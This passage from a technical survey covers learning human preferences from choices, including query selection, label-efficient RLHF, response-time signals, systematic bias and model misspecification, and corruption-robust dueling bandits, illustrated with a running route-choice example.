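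For larger sets, the learner can repeatedly add the option that helps most. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this greedy method and cites a guarantee that the resulting set has at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best set's expected utility of selection. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the total utility, not the improvement. In the example, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.60, while C alone already gives 0.85.

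### Questions that people can answer

Robotics researchers often choose questions to pin down the weights themselves, since a robot may use them in many different tasks. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) proposed volume removal, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most probability from the distribution over weights. With $P(y)$ the learner's prediction that the person will pick $y$, the amount removed is

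$$1-\sum_{y\in Q}P(y)^2.$$

Volume removal is largest when the learner considers all answers equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that a question with identical options meets this condition, so it maximises volume removal while revealing nothing. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second, and asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search usually gets stuck at some other question before finding the useless one.

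They maximise information gain instead:

$$H(\text{answer})-\mathbb E_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is high when even someone who knew the weights couldn't predict it, because the person finds the options hard to tell apart. The best questions are therefore ones the person can answer easily but whose answers the learner finds hard to predict.

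For the three possible drivers at $\lambda=10$, the criteria disagree:

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) | EVOI | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or an identical copy | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| A or B | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.076 | 6% |
| B or C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.032 | 9% |
| A or C | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.094 | 1% |

Volume removal ranks the useless question first and the best one last. Information gain and EVOI agree here, but they can disagree. At $\lambda=1$, where every EVOI is zero, "A or B?" still provides 0.08 bits, so a learner using information gain keeps asking. But that learner can also waste questions. If only the weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(0.8,\,0.6)$ remain possible, C is best under both, so learning which is right has no value unless a later menu lacks C.

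Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on people. In two simulations, fifteen participants compared ways of driving a car and ways for a robot to toss objects into baskets. Twelve compared movements of a real robot arm. In each task, they answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks ($p<0.005$). In the two simulations, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options apart. When participants then saw the behaviour each method had learned in these simulations, they preferred the information-gain version ($p<0.05$). The samples are small, but this last result matters most because it concerns what people wanted, not just how the questions felt.

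A learner that chooses greedily and asks $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions as the best sequence contains is also guaranteed at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of that sequence's information. Bıyık and colleagues also show that the learner should stop when no question's information justifies the burden of asking it. Both results rely on diminishing returns, meaning that earlier answers can only reduce what a later question adds on average. Returns diminish in this way when the questions are fixed in advance, but a learner that adapts its questions may do better by continuing, because one answer can reveal which question would be informative next.

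### Which comparisons need a label?

When researchers train language models on human feedback, they usually draw prompts at random and pay people to compare pairs of responses. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) construct a case where random prompts fail. It has $N$ prompts with two responses each. The better response is simply higher on the first feature for every prompt but one, where it is lower on the first feature and higher on the second. The true reward gap is $\ln(N-1)$ for every prompt, so people almost never err.

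With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the learner never draws the unusual prompt and never sees a mistake. Maximum likelihood then puts all the weight on the first feature, and the learner chooses the wrong response to the unusual prompt, for a loss of about 9.2. A learner that tracked its uncertainty would ask about that prompt early, because no label had tested the second feature.

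This example shows that random sampling can miss something important, but only if loss is measured on the worst prompt, as Das and colleagues do. Averaged over all the prompts, the loss is about 0.0009. The example also works only when the learner has far fewer labels than prompts, so it doesn't show that random sampling fails regardless of how many labels the learner collects.

Their own method picks the prompt and pair of responses it is most uncertain about, much like Maximum-Informative-Pair. After $T$ labels, the loss on the worst prompt is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the link function. This bound leaves out logarithmic factors and the length of the weight vector.

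In an experiment on film reviews, a reward model trained on 5 percent of the labels chosen this way was more accurate than one trained on 40 percent chosen at random. On a dialogue task, the language model trained with this method beat the one trained with random sampling 60 percent of the time. Classifiers and reward models supplied the preferences in these tests. For the dialogue task, Das and colleagues raised the share of nearly tied pairs from 43 to 56 percent, which makes random sampling look worse.

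Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, study a learner that can't choose the prompts but can decide whether to request a label. Their bounds depend on $\Delta$, the smallest utility gap between a best response and one that is not best. Up to logarithms, they prove

$$\text{regret}\lesssim\frac{d^2}{\Delta},\qquad\text{labels}\lesssim\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2},$$

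however many rounds there are. If the learner requests a label every time, their bound is $d\sqrt T$ on regret, with $T$ labels.

The learner requests a label only when its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold proportional to $\Delta/\sqrt d$. Every label reduces the uncertainty, so the learner requests at most about $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels. In the other rounds, its error is too small for it to choose a response that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ or more. Every suboptimal response is at least that much worse, so the learner must choose a best response in those rounds.

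The learner has to know $\Delta$ in advance, and near-ties make both bounds very large. The regret also covers only the first of the two responses. The algorithm picks the second at random in every round, so regret averaged over both would generally grow in proportion to $T$.

For language models, Ji and colleagues use a simpler rule. If the model predicts a large enough reward gap, it trains on its own prediction, and otherwise it requests a label. (Their formula reverses the inequality, but in their results a higher threshold leads to more labels, which fits the rule as described here.) With 32,000 labels instead of 62,000, the average score on six benchmarks was 59.0, compared with 58.7 for standard training. The whole advantage came from TruthfulQA, and the average on the other five benchmarks was about 0.3 points lower. Using about half the labels with little overall loss is still useful,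 but the theorem doesn't cover this version of the method.

### Response times as a free signal

People tend to answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people use this themselves to judge how strongly others feel, even while bargaining. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. Evidence for one option over the other accumulates at an average rate equal to the utility difference $\delta$, plus random noise, until it reaches a barrier at $a$ or $-a$. The resulting choices follow the Luce rule with $\lambda=2a$, and the average decision time is

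$$\mathbb E[t]=\frac{a\tanh(a\delta)}{\delta}.$$

If the choice $c$ is coded as 1 or $-1$, then $\delta/a=\mathbb E[c]/\mathbb E[t]$. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this identity to estimate the weights. It divides the average choice by the average time for each pair, then fits the weights to these ratios by linear regression.

We can work out the gain for a single pair. At the moment of decision, the evidence $ac$ equals $\delta t$ plus noise whose variance averages $\mathbb E[t]$. The estimate of $\delta$ from $n$ answers therefore has a variance of about $1/(n\,\mathbb E[t])$, so each answer carries information $\mathbb E[t]$. These are the figures for $\lambda=10$, with time in units that give the noise a variance of 1 per unit:

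| Utility difference | Information from the choice alone | With response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.7 | 23.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.0045 | 5.0 |

Using response times as well as choices reduces the number of answers needed to estimate a difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 from about 22,000 to 20. Response times add almost nothing when the options are close. They help most when the person chooses so consistently that it is hard to tell from the choices alone how strong the preference is.

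This calculation assumes that the model is exactly right and that the learner knows $a$. The 2024 paper fitted the model to participants in three real datasets and then simulated their answers. Under a fixed time budget, the learner that used response times identified the best option more reliably in all three. Among learners that used choices alone, the one that looked for close comparisons did worse, partly because people take longer over close comparisons and so answer fewer of them.

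Many systems can't choose their questions. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that response times also help when the pairs arrive at random. With linear rewards, the variance of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their estimate grows only polynomially. Their method first makes rough estimates of the rewards and the average response times, then refits the rewards with a loss function designed so that small errors in the first estimates largely cancel. It had lower error and lower regret on a set of about 500,000 generated images, though the choices and response times were simulated.

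Evidence from real response times is scarcer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses recorded choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later to estimate the participants' average preferences from pooled anonymous answers. The estimate with response times was closer to that average than the Bradley-Terry estimate at nearly every sample size.

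Response times are often already available. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments not designed to study them record time stamps. They are harder to interpret outside a laboratory, because a crowdworker may be distracted and, when the options are long texts, the time includes reading, which varies with the text. A learner that ignores this could infer a weak preference when the person only needed more time to read a long answer.

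### Low regret while asking, or a good option at the end?

Whether these two goals conflict depends on which options the person actually gets, as does the choice between weak and average regret. Suppose the three possible drivers would all answer "A or C?" without error. If the driver gets the route they pick, the expected utility is 0.95, compared with 0.85 from recommending C, so the question improves the current trip as well as later ones. But if the driver has to try both routes before answering, the average utility of the two trips is only 0.70. If the routes are just pictures on a screen, the question only takes up the driver's time.

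When the person bears the cost of both options, the goals can pull far apart. Suppose only B and C are left, $\lambda=10$, and there are 100 rounds. Comparing B with C costs an average of 0.1 per round, while offering the better option alone costs nothing but teaches the learner nothing. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of ranking the two wrongly after $n$ comparisons is at most $e^{-0.29n}$. The expected total regret is therefore at most

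$$0.1\,n+0.2\,(100-n)\,e^{-0.29n},$$

which is lowest at about 14 comparisons, with a value of 1.7. The learner then commits to one route with up to a 1.7 percent chance of being wrong. A learner judged only on its final recommendation would compare them in all 100 rounds. Its chance of error would be below one in a trillion, but its regret while asking would be 10.

If menus keep coming from the same distribution, a regret guarantee also limits the loss of the final policy. The learner can pick one of its $T$ past recommendation rules at random and use it from then on. That rule's expected loss on a new menu is the expected average regret, $\mathbb E[R_T]/T$, so a $\sqrt T$ bound on regret becomes a $1/\sqrt T$ bound on the final loss. A bound on the final policy's loss, like that of Das and colleagues, doesn't limit regret, because the learner may have shown people poor responses in every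 earlier round.

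## What if the errors are systematic, or their form is unknown?

Suppose the driver in the running example always chooses as if only the first feature mattered, perhaps because the map service shows travel time in large type and everything else in small type. They take A whenever the menu is A, B and C, although C is worth $0.4$ more to them. A learner that treats these choices as reliable offers A and loses $0.4$ in every round, so its regret is $0.4\,T$. Observing more choices only makes it more confident in the wrong weights.

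Allowing for a possible bias doesn't help the learner much. As with the two earlier drivers who both always took A, another driver might make the same choices as the biased one on every menu because their weights really are $(1,\,0)$. Offering A gives a regret of $0.4$ with the biased driver, and offering C gives a regret of $0.4$ with the other. No matter how the learner mixes its offers, its average regret is at least $0.2$ per round with one of them.

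### One set of choices, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this problem. They split behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The learner sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless.

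Here are four explanations of a driver who always takes the option with the most of the first feature:

| Weights | How the driver chooses | Best of A, B and C | Loss from offering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0)$ | Takes the best option | A | 0 |
| $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | Ignores the second feature | C | 0.4 |
| $(-1,\,0)$ | Takes the worst option | B | 1 |
| $(0,\,0)$ | Follows a habit | All equal | 0 |

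All four predict the same choices on every possible menu. This ambiguity is worse than the earlier ones, such as the unknown scale of utility, which doesn't affect which option is best. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. With two options worth between $-1$ and $1$, always offering the same option can lose 2, while choosing by coin toss has an expected loss of at most 1, which is exactly half.

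Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They show that three explanations are always among the simplest: the person wants exactly what they do, the person wants the opposite and always fails, or the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any sensible explanation also produces another of about the same length that predicts the same behaviour.

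Whether two explanations are about the same length depends on the programming language. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference makes the shorter explanation about a thousand times as likely. The prior may therefore favour one of the mirror images, but which one depends on the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is mostly qualitative. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify many such details. The problem of mirror images doesn't depend on this conjecture.

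### Assumptions and evidence that can separate preference from error

People often agree about each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as an error, and that a learner needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. The reasonable-user condition is one such assumption. It rules out the driver who takes the worst option, but also the driver who ignores the second feature, and that driver could easily exist.

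The learner could also ask the driver whether taking A was a mistake. The answer is useful evidence, but it is also behaviour, so the learner must assume something about how the driver's answers relate to what the driver wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, try to learn the planner from data. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, when the student had underestimated the work.

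Their method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because someone who always minimises the reverse of their reward function also plans consistently. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- The learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It can train a neural network to imitate the person's planning there, then search for the rewards that best explain their behaviour elsewhere.
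- The person is close to optimal. The learner then fits the planner and the rewards together, starting from near-optimal planning.

In simulations with several biases, learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network was an inaccurate planner, and this hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need to combine data with what is already known about human biases.

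A learner that knows a person's bias exactly may still be unable to learn their preferences. If the driver ignores the second feature completely, their choices carry no information about its weight, so the learner can't tell whether to offer A or C. If the driver instead gives the second feature half its true weight, the learner can recover the right weights by doubling its estimate for that feature.

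Other known biases help the learner. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a simulated person can reach one of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist heads for the larger reward and so shows the learner which one it is.

### Which guarantees survive a systematic bias?

Online gradient descent keeps its $2\sqrt T$ bound against the driver's own choices, but the driver's cumulative shortfall adds $0.4\,T$ to the bound against the best option.

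The Choice Perceptron's guarantee fails. When the learner offers all three options and the driver picks A, the gain is $0.6-0.9=-0.3$, so each such answer moves the estimate away from the true weights.

Coactive learning limits the size of the errors but doesn't require them to be random, so its bound can still be useful when some errors are systematic. For example, a driver who always answers A with B, and B with C, makes a predictable mistake, but the bound holds with $\alpha=0.5$ and no slack. The bound doesn't help if the driver keeps accepting A.

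The loss from a systematic error also depends on the menu. A driver who gives the second feature half its true weight chooses as if their weights were $(0.6,\,0.4)$. They still take C from the full menu, because it scores $0.68$ against $0.6$ for A and $0.4$ for B. They lose $0.2$ only when C is missing, because they then take A instead of B. If such menus are rare, the cumulative shortfall stays small and the bounds that depend on it remain useful.

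### What a slightly wrong model costs

No model of human choice is exactly right, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows this for a learner that fits reward parameters by maximum likelihood to a person's recorded actions. These actions can vary continuously, like the thrust of an engine.

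For any assumed model and any set of recordings, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation and for every reward function. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. With continuous actions, a narrow spike in the probability density can be very tall while containing almost no probability. The person's behaviour is therefore nearly indistinguishable from the model's overall, but the likelihood of the recordings is completely different. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since it requires a bias at exactly the actions that happened to be recorded.

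They therefore add a condition that excludes such spikes. The logarithm of the probability of each action must curve downwards in the reward parameters at a rate of at least $c>0$, both for the person and for the model. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. The expected squared error then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}},$$

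where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, at the true rewards. The squared error is at most proportional to the model error, so halving the model error reduces the bound on the distance itself by only about 30 percent.

The constant $c$ can be small. Suppose the only unknown is the difference in utility between two options, and this is at most 1. Under the Luce rule, $c$ is then the smallest amount of information in one answer. From the figures for pairwise choices, $2/c$ is about 10 at $\lambda=1$ and 440 at $\lambda=10$. When choices are very consistent, small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred size of a preference.

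The inequality gives a bound on regret because the loss per round is at most the error in the weights times the distance between two feature vectors. With unit norms, the expected loss per round is at most $2\sqrt{2\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}/c}$. With a wrong model, regret can therefore still grow in proportion to $T$, but the bound on its rate of growth falls as the model improves. With $c=0.2$, the bound guarantees a loss below $0.1$ per round only if the divergence is below $0.00025$. For a choice that the person makes 60 percent of the time, the model must predict that frequency to within about one percentage point.

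Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for specific biases, including myopia. Suppose there are four actions and rewards of at most 1, and the person discounts the future by a factor of $0.9$ per step while the learner assumes $0.95$. Their formula gives a bound of 80. This is too large to be useful, since even a model with uniformly random actions would have a divergence of at most $\ln 4\approx1.4$.

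Hong and colleagues' experiments gave more favourable results. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar landing game, the error in the inferred rewards grew gradually with the model error. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game, with the position of the landing pad as the unknown parameter. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the recordings, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce increasingly accurate models. More accurate models gave more accurate estimates of the pad's position, with no sudden failures. The test covered one unknown parameter and one way of gradually correcting a wrong model, and the simulated person was a policy trained on all ten players together.

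Related results are less encouraging. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a wide class of models tolerates no error in the assumed discount factor or in how actions affect the world. The conclusions differ partly because Hong and colleagues assume that the person's behaviour identifies a unique reward function. Without this assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour at one discount factor, and they can disagree sharply at a slightly different one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the Boltzmann model is still much more robust than the assumption of perfect choice, which tolerates no misspecification.

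### Misjudging λ

The Boltzmann model can still work when the assumed λ is wrong. Choices depend only on the product $\lambda w^*$, so a learner that assumes $\lambda=1$ for a driver with $\lambda=10$ eventually infers weights ten times too large but still ranks every option correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the corresponding result for whole policies. But this requires plenty of data, all generated with the same λ.

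With little data, overestimating λ is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the real driver, among the three possible drivers used earlier to compare questions, has weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\lambda=1$, and the learner asks "A or C?" five times. If the learner assumes $\lambda=10$, it recommends A whenever most answers favour A, which happens 32 percent of the time. If it assumes $\lambda=1$, it recommends A only if at least four answers favour A, which happens 9 percent of the time.

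Underestimating λ mostly slows the learner down. Suppose the real driver has weights $(1,\,0)$ and never errs. A learner that assumes $\lambda=10$ recommends A after one answer, and one that assumes $\lambda=1$ does so after three.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains the asymmetry. The probability of a mistaken answer under the true rewards falls exponentially as the assumed λ rises, from 0.40 at $\lambda=1$ to 0.018 at $\lambda=10$ in the example. If the person never makes mistakes, the true rewards remain a best fit at any λ. The paper therefore recommends underestimating λ rather than overestimating it, although at $\lambda=0$ all rewards fit equally well and the learner learns nothing.

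A wrong λ can do permanent damage when the learner combines different kinds of feedback. Suppose the driver compares routes on a screen with $\lambda=10$ but chooses with $\lambda=0.1$ while driving. The comparisons test only the first feature, and the choices on the road test only the second. A learner that assumes $\lambda=1$ for both infers the weights $(10\cdot0.6,\;0.1\cdot0.8)=(6,\,0.08)$. It concludes that the first feature matters 75 times as much as the second, when the second matters more. It then offers A forever, at a loss of $0.4$ per round. The damage would be smaller if both kinds of feedback tested both features.

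The paper tests this problem with simulated people who give three kinds of feedback: they demonstrate a task ($\lambda=0.1$), compare two examples of behaviour ($\lambda=10$), and press a stop button ($\lambda=1$). The learner chooses which kind to request, so $\lambda$ affects both its requests and how it interprets the answers. In this test, the correct $\lambda$ mattered especially for choosing requests, because a learner that assumed $\lambda=1$ throughout underestimated how useful comparisons were. When demonstrations were the most reliable kind but the learner overestimated $\lambda$ for all three, the correct $\lambda$ mattered more for interpreting the answers.

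Comparisons can be better than demonstrations even when λ is the same for every kind of feedback. A demonstration is a choice among all possible actions, so a person with low λ will often do something uninformative. A comparison limits them to two well-chosen options.

In one study, seven people each gave five demonstrations, using deliberately slippery controls, and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. When the learner was inferring one reward function, estimating λ from the other four improved learning from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, and helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The sample is very small, and the method relies on telling people what to want during calibration.

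Estimating λ also can't show whether the model has found the right preferences. For simulated people who discounted the future by a factor of $0.1$ per step, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely under nearly every reward function, so a good fit was only weak evidence of which one was true.

### Limiting the total amount of error

Another approach leaves the form of the errors open but limits their number. The person first chooses by the assumed rule, such as the Luce rule, and an adversary may then reverse the answer. The corruption budget $C$ is the maximum number of reversals over all $T$ rounds. Random mistakes under the Luce rule don't count towards it.

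In *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) study a fixed list of $K$ options, one of which beats each of the others more than half the time. They show that only on the order of $\log T$ reversals can make the regret of several earlier algorithms proportional to $T$. An algorithm that rules out options after enough losses can discard the best one early and never test it again.

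Their algorithm never stops testing any option. In each round, it compares its current favourite with a randomly chosen challenger, and it is more likely to choose challengers that seem close to the best. A challenger that has won most of its comparisons with the favourite replaces it. The algorithm runs in periods of increasing length. It estimates how good each challenger is using only comparisons from the latest period, so early reversals eventually stop affecting these estimates.

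The reversals add a term of order

$$\frac{K^2C_*}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

to the regret, where $C_*$ counts only reversals in comparisons with the best option, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest margin above one half by which the best option wins. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C_*$. With ten options and a margin of 0.1, each reversal can add about 1,000 to the bound, leaving out constants. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) improves on this and keeps regret sublinear whenever $C$ grows more slowly than $T$.

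### Giving uncertain rounds less weight

For utilities that are linear in $d$ features, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* gives an algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt T+dC$, up to logarithmic factors and the link-slope constant. The algorithm adapts a weighting method from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022), where the learner observes numerical rewards.

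As in Maximum-Informative-Pair, let $\Delta_t$ be the difference in features between the two options and $\nu_t=\|\Delta_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ the learner's uncertainty about the pair. An answer about a very uncertain pair can move the estimate a long way, so that is where a reversal does the most harm. The learner therefore multiplies each answer's contribution to the likelihood by

$$m_t=\min\{1,\;\tau/\nu_t\},$$

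and uses the same weights in the matrix $V_t$. The bound follows in four steps, leaving out logarithms and the slope of the link function.

1. One reversal shifts the estimate by at most $m_t\nu_t\le\tau$, so $C$ reversals shift it by at most $\tau C$. Setting $\tau=\sqrt d/C$ limits the total shift to $\sqrt d$. The confidence radius is already of order $\sqrt d$ without corruption, so its order doesn't change.
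2. Regret in a round is at most of order $\sqrt d\,\nu_t$, the radius times the uncertainty.
3. Rounds with $\nu_t\le\tau$ have full weight. Their uncertainties add up to at most order $\sqrt{dT}$, which contributes $d\sqrt T$ to the regret.
4. In the other rounds, $m_t\nu_t^2=\tau\nu_t$. The sum of $m_t\nu_t^2$ is at most of order $d$, so these uncertainties add up to at most $d/\tau=\sqrt d\,C$. They contribute $dC$ to the regret.

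Without the weights, the radius would have to grow to about $\sqrt d+C$, and the corruption term would be $C\sqrt{dT}$. With ten features, a million rounds and 1,000 reversals, the weighted bound is about 20,000, or 0.02 per round. The unweighted bound is over three million, which is more than the learner could lose.

The slope weighting described earlier, also from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, doesn't remove the link-slope constant from the corruption term. The adversary can choose to reverse answers only for pairs whose outcome is nearly certain, where a surprising answer misleads the learner most.

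A systematic bias quickly exhausts any budget. At $\lambda=10$, the Luce rule predicts that the driver picks A over C 2 percent of the time, so a driver who always picks A uses about $0.98$ units of budget per question. Even a slightly wrong link function counts as unending corruption. One driver described earlier prefers B to A 76 percent of the time and C to B 96 percent, although both gaps in utility are $0.2$. Any link function must be wrong by at least ten percentage points on one of these pairs, so reproducing this driver's answers takes at least one reversal for every ten questions about that pair.

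### Why regret must grow with C

Suppose the learner must find out which of two options is better when they differ by $0.2$ and $\lambda=1$. The person picks the better one 55 percent of the time. An adversary can make the answers look like coin tosses by reversing about one in twenty. With 100 reversals, it can do this for about 2,000 rounds. The learner can't tell which option is better during those rounds and loses an average of $0.1$ per round, for a total of 200, or two per reversal. With a smaller gap, the learner loses less per round, but the adversary needs proportionally fewer reversals to hide the gap, so the total stays about the same.

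The factor $d$ appears when one of about $d$ unrelated options is better than the rest. The adversary only has to interfere with comparisons that include the best option. The learner doesn't know which these are, so it spends most of its rounds on other comparisons, and the adversary's budget lasts about $d$ times as long. The 2024 paper proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order $d\sqrt T+dC$ on some problem. For ordinary bandits with numerical rewards, *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) had already shown that an algorithm with optimal regret on clean data must lose an amount proportional to $C$ on corrupted data, even if it knows $C$.

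The weighted algorithm needs a guess $\bar C$ in place of the unknown $C$. If the guess is high enough, regret is of order $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$. If it is too low, regret may grow in proportion to $T$. Setting $\bar C=\sqrt T$ keeps the bound at the same order as without corruption, even with 1,000 reversals in a million rounds. No algorithm can do much better, because one with near-optimal regret on clean answers cannot also guarantee sublinear regret once $C$ is well above $\sqrt T$.

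Agarwal and colleagues don't need a guess because their adversary must act before it sees which pair the learner picks, so randomising the pairs offers some protection. This assumption suits fake reviews written in advance, but not a person's own misjudgements, which depend on the options in front of them.

Later work extends the corruption model in other ways. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) allows answers to arrive late, and *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) allows numerical rewards with occasional extreme values. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) considers total corruption of order $T^\rho$, which would fit a person whose errors shrink with experience when $\rho<1$.

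## What if the person is still learning what they like?

Suppose a driver who has just moved to a city tries each of the three routes once. A and B feel worth their usual $0.6$ and $0.8$, but an accident holds up traffic on C that day, so C feels worth only $0.5$. The driver then takes B every day, so nothing corrects their first impression of C. A learner that assumes the Luce rule becomes more confident that B is best each time the driver chooses it.

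This error differs from random noise because it depends on the person's earlier choices, and from a fixed bias because it can disappear with experience. But recommending the best option may not be enough. Yao and colleagues point out that a person who underestimates an option may reject it and so never find out how good it is.

A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the person learns. Some papers assume that the person's estimates of utility approach the truth at a known rate. Others assume that the regret of the person's own choices grows more slowly than $T$, or that the person follows the Luce rule with improving estimates. In all these models, the person gradually discovers a fixed utility function. If experience changes the person's tastes, there is no fixed $w^*$ to measure regret against.

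### Giving the person experience before trusting the answers

In the model of Yao and colleagues, the learner offers two options in each round, and the person picks one and experiences it. The person's estimate $\hat w_t$ of their own weights is most accurate for the kinds of options they have experienced most. Leaving out a factor for the confidence level, the error for an option $y$ is at most

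$$\big|\langle\hat w_t-w^*,\phi(y)\rangle\big|\le c\,t^{\gamma}\,\|\phi(y)\|_{V_t^{-1}},\qquad V_t=V_0+\sum_{s<t}\phi(\bar y_s)\phi(\bar y_s)^\top.$$

Here $\bar y_s$ is the option the person picked in round $s$, $V_0$ represents experience from before the first round, and $c$ is a constant. The person may also add or subtract a bonus of up to the same order, which allows for both curious and cautious people.

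The exponent $\gamma$ describes how slowly the person learns. Someone who learns as efficiently as linear regression has $\gamma$ close to zero. At $\gamma=1/2$, the person's errors may never shrink, and no learner can guarantee that average regret approaches zero. Suppose it is round 10,000, $c=1$ and the person had no earlier experience. For an option with a single feature that they have experienced 2,500 times, the error is at most $0.02$ at $\gamma=0$ and $0.13$ at $\gamma=0.2$. If they have experienced it only four times, these limits are $0.5$ and $3.2$.

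The errors aren't random, so the learner can't rely on averaging them out, but it can limit how large they are. Yao and colleagues' algorithm, the noise-robust active ellipsoid search, keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with high probability. Each round works as follows.

1. The learner finds two options that would test one of the directions in which the ellipsoid is widest. It calculates how far the person's inexperience could distort the answer.
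2. If the possible distortion is less than about $1/d$ of the ellipsoid's half-width in that direction, the learner asks the question. It discards the weights that the answer rules out, with a margin for the distortion, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With a larger distortion, this new ellipsoid would be no smaller than the old one.
3. Otherwise, the learner offers two options that will give the person experience where they have least, and makes no use of the answer.
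4. After $T_0$ rounds, the learner stops asking questions and offers the option that is best for weights along the ellipsoid's longest axis.

The ellipsoid gradually shrinks to a needle pointing along $w^*$. If the person already knew their preferences and there were five features, about 320 questions would determine this direction to within $0.01$, according to Yao and colleagues' bound.

For a person who is still learning, total regret is at most of order

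$$d^2\,T^{1/2+\gamma},$$

up to logarithms. A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the learner spends $n$ rounds giving the person experience, at a cost of order $n$. The remaining error in the weights is then about $T^\gamma/\sqrt n$. If the options fill a ball, a small error in the weights moves the offer slightly along the surface, where utility is nearly flat around the best option. The loss per round is therefore proportional to the square of the error, and the total cost is about

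$$n+T\cdot\frac{T^{2\gamma}}{n}.$$

This is lowest at $n=T^{1/2+\gamma}$, where both terms are of the same order as the bound. For $T=10{,}000$ rounds, that $n$ is 100 when $\gamma=0$ and about 630 when $\gamma=0.2$.

The theorem requires a menu like this, with a curved boundary and options packed closely together, so it doesn't apply to a driver choosing among three routes.

Yao and colleagues also prove that for every $\gamma>0$ and large enough $T$, some person causes regret of at least about $0.034\,(d-1)\sqrt T$. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, this lower bound grows with $T$ at nearly the same rate as the upper bound. The lower bound doesn't increase with $\gamma$, so it left open whether a person who learns more slowly must cause more regret.

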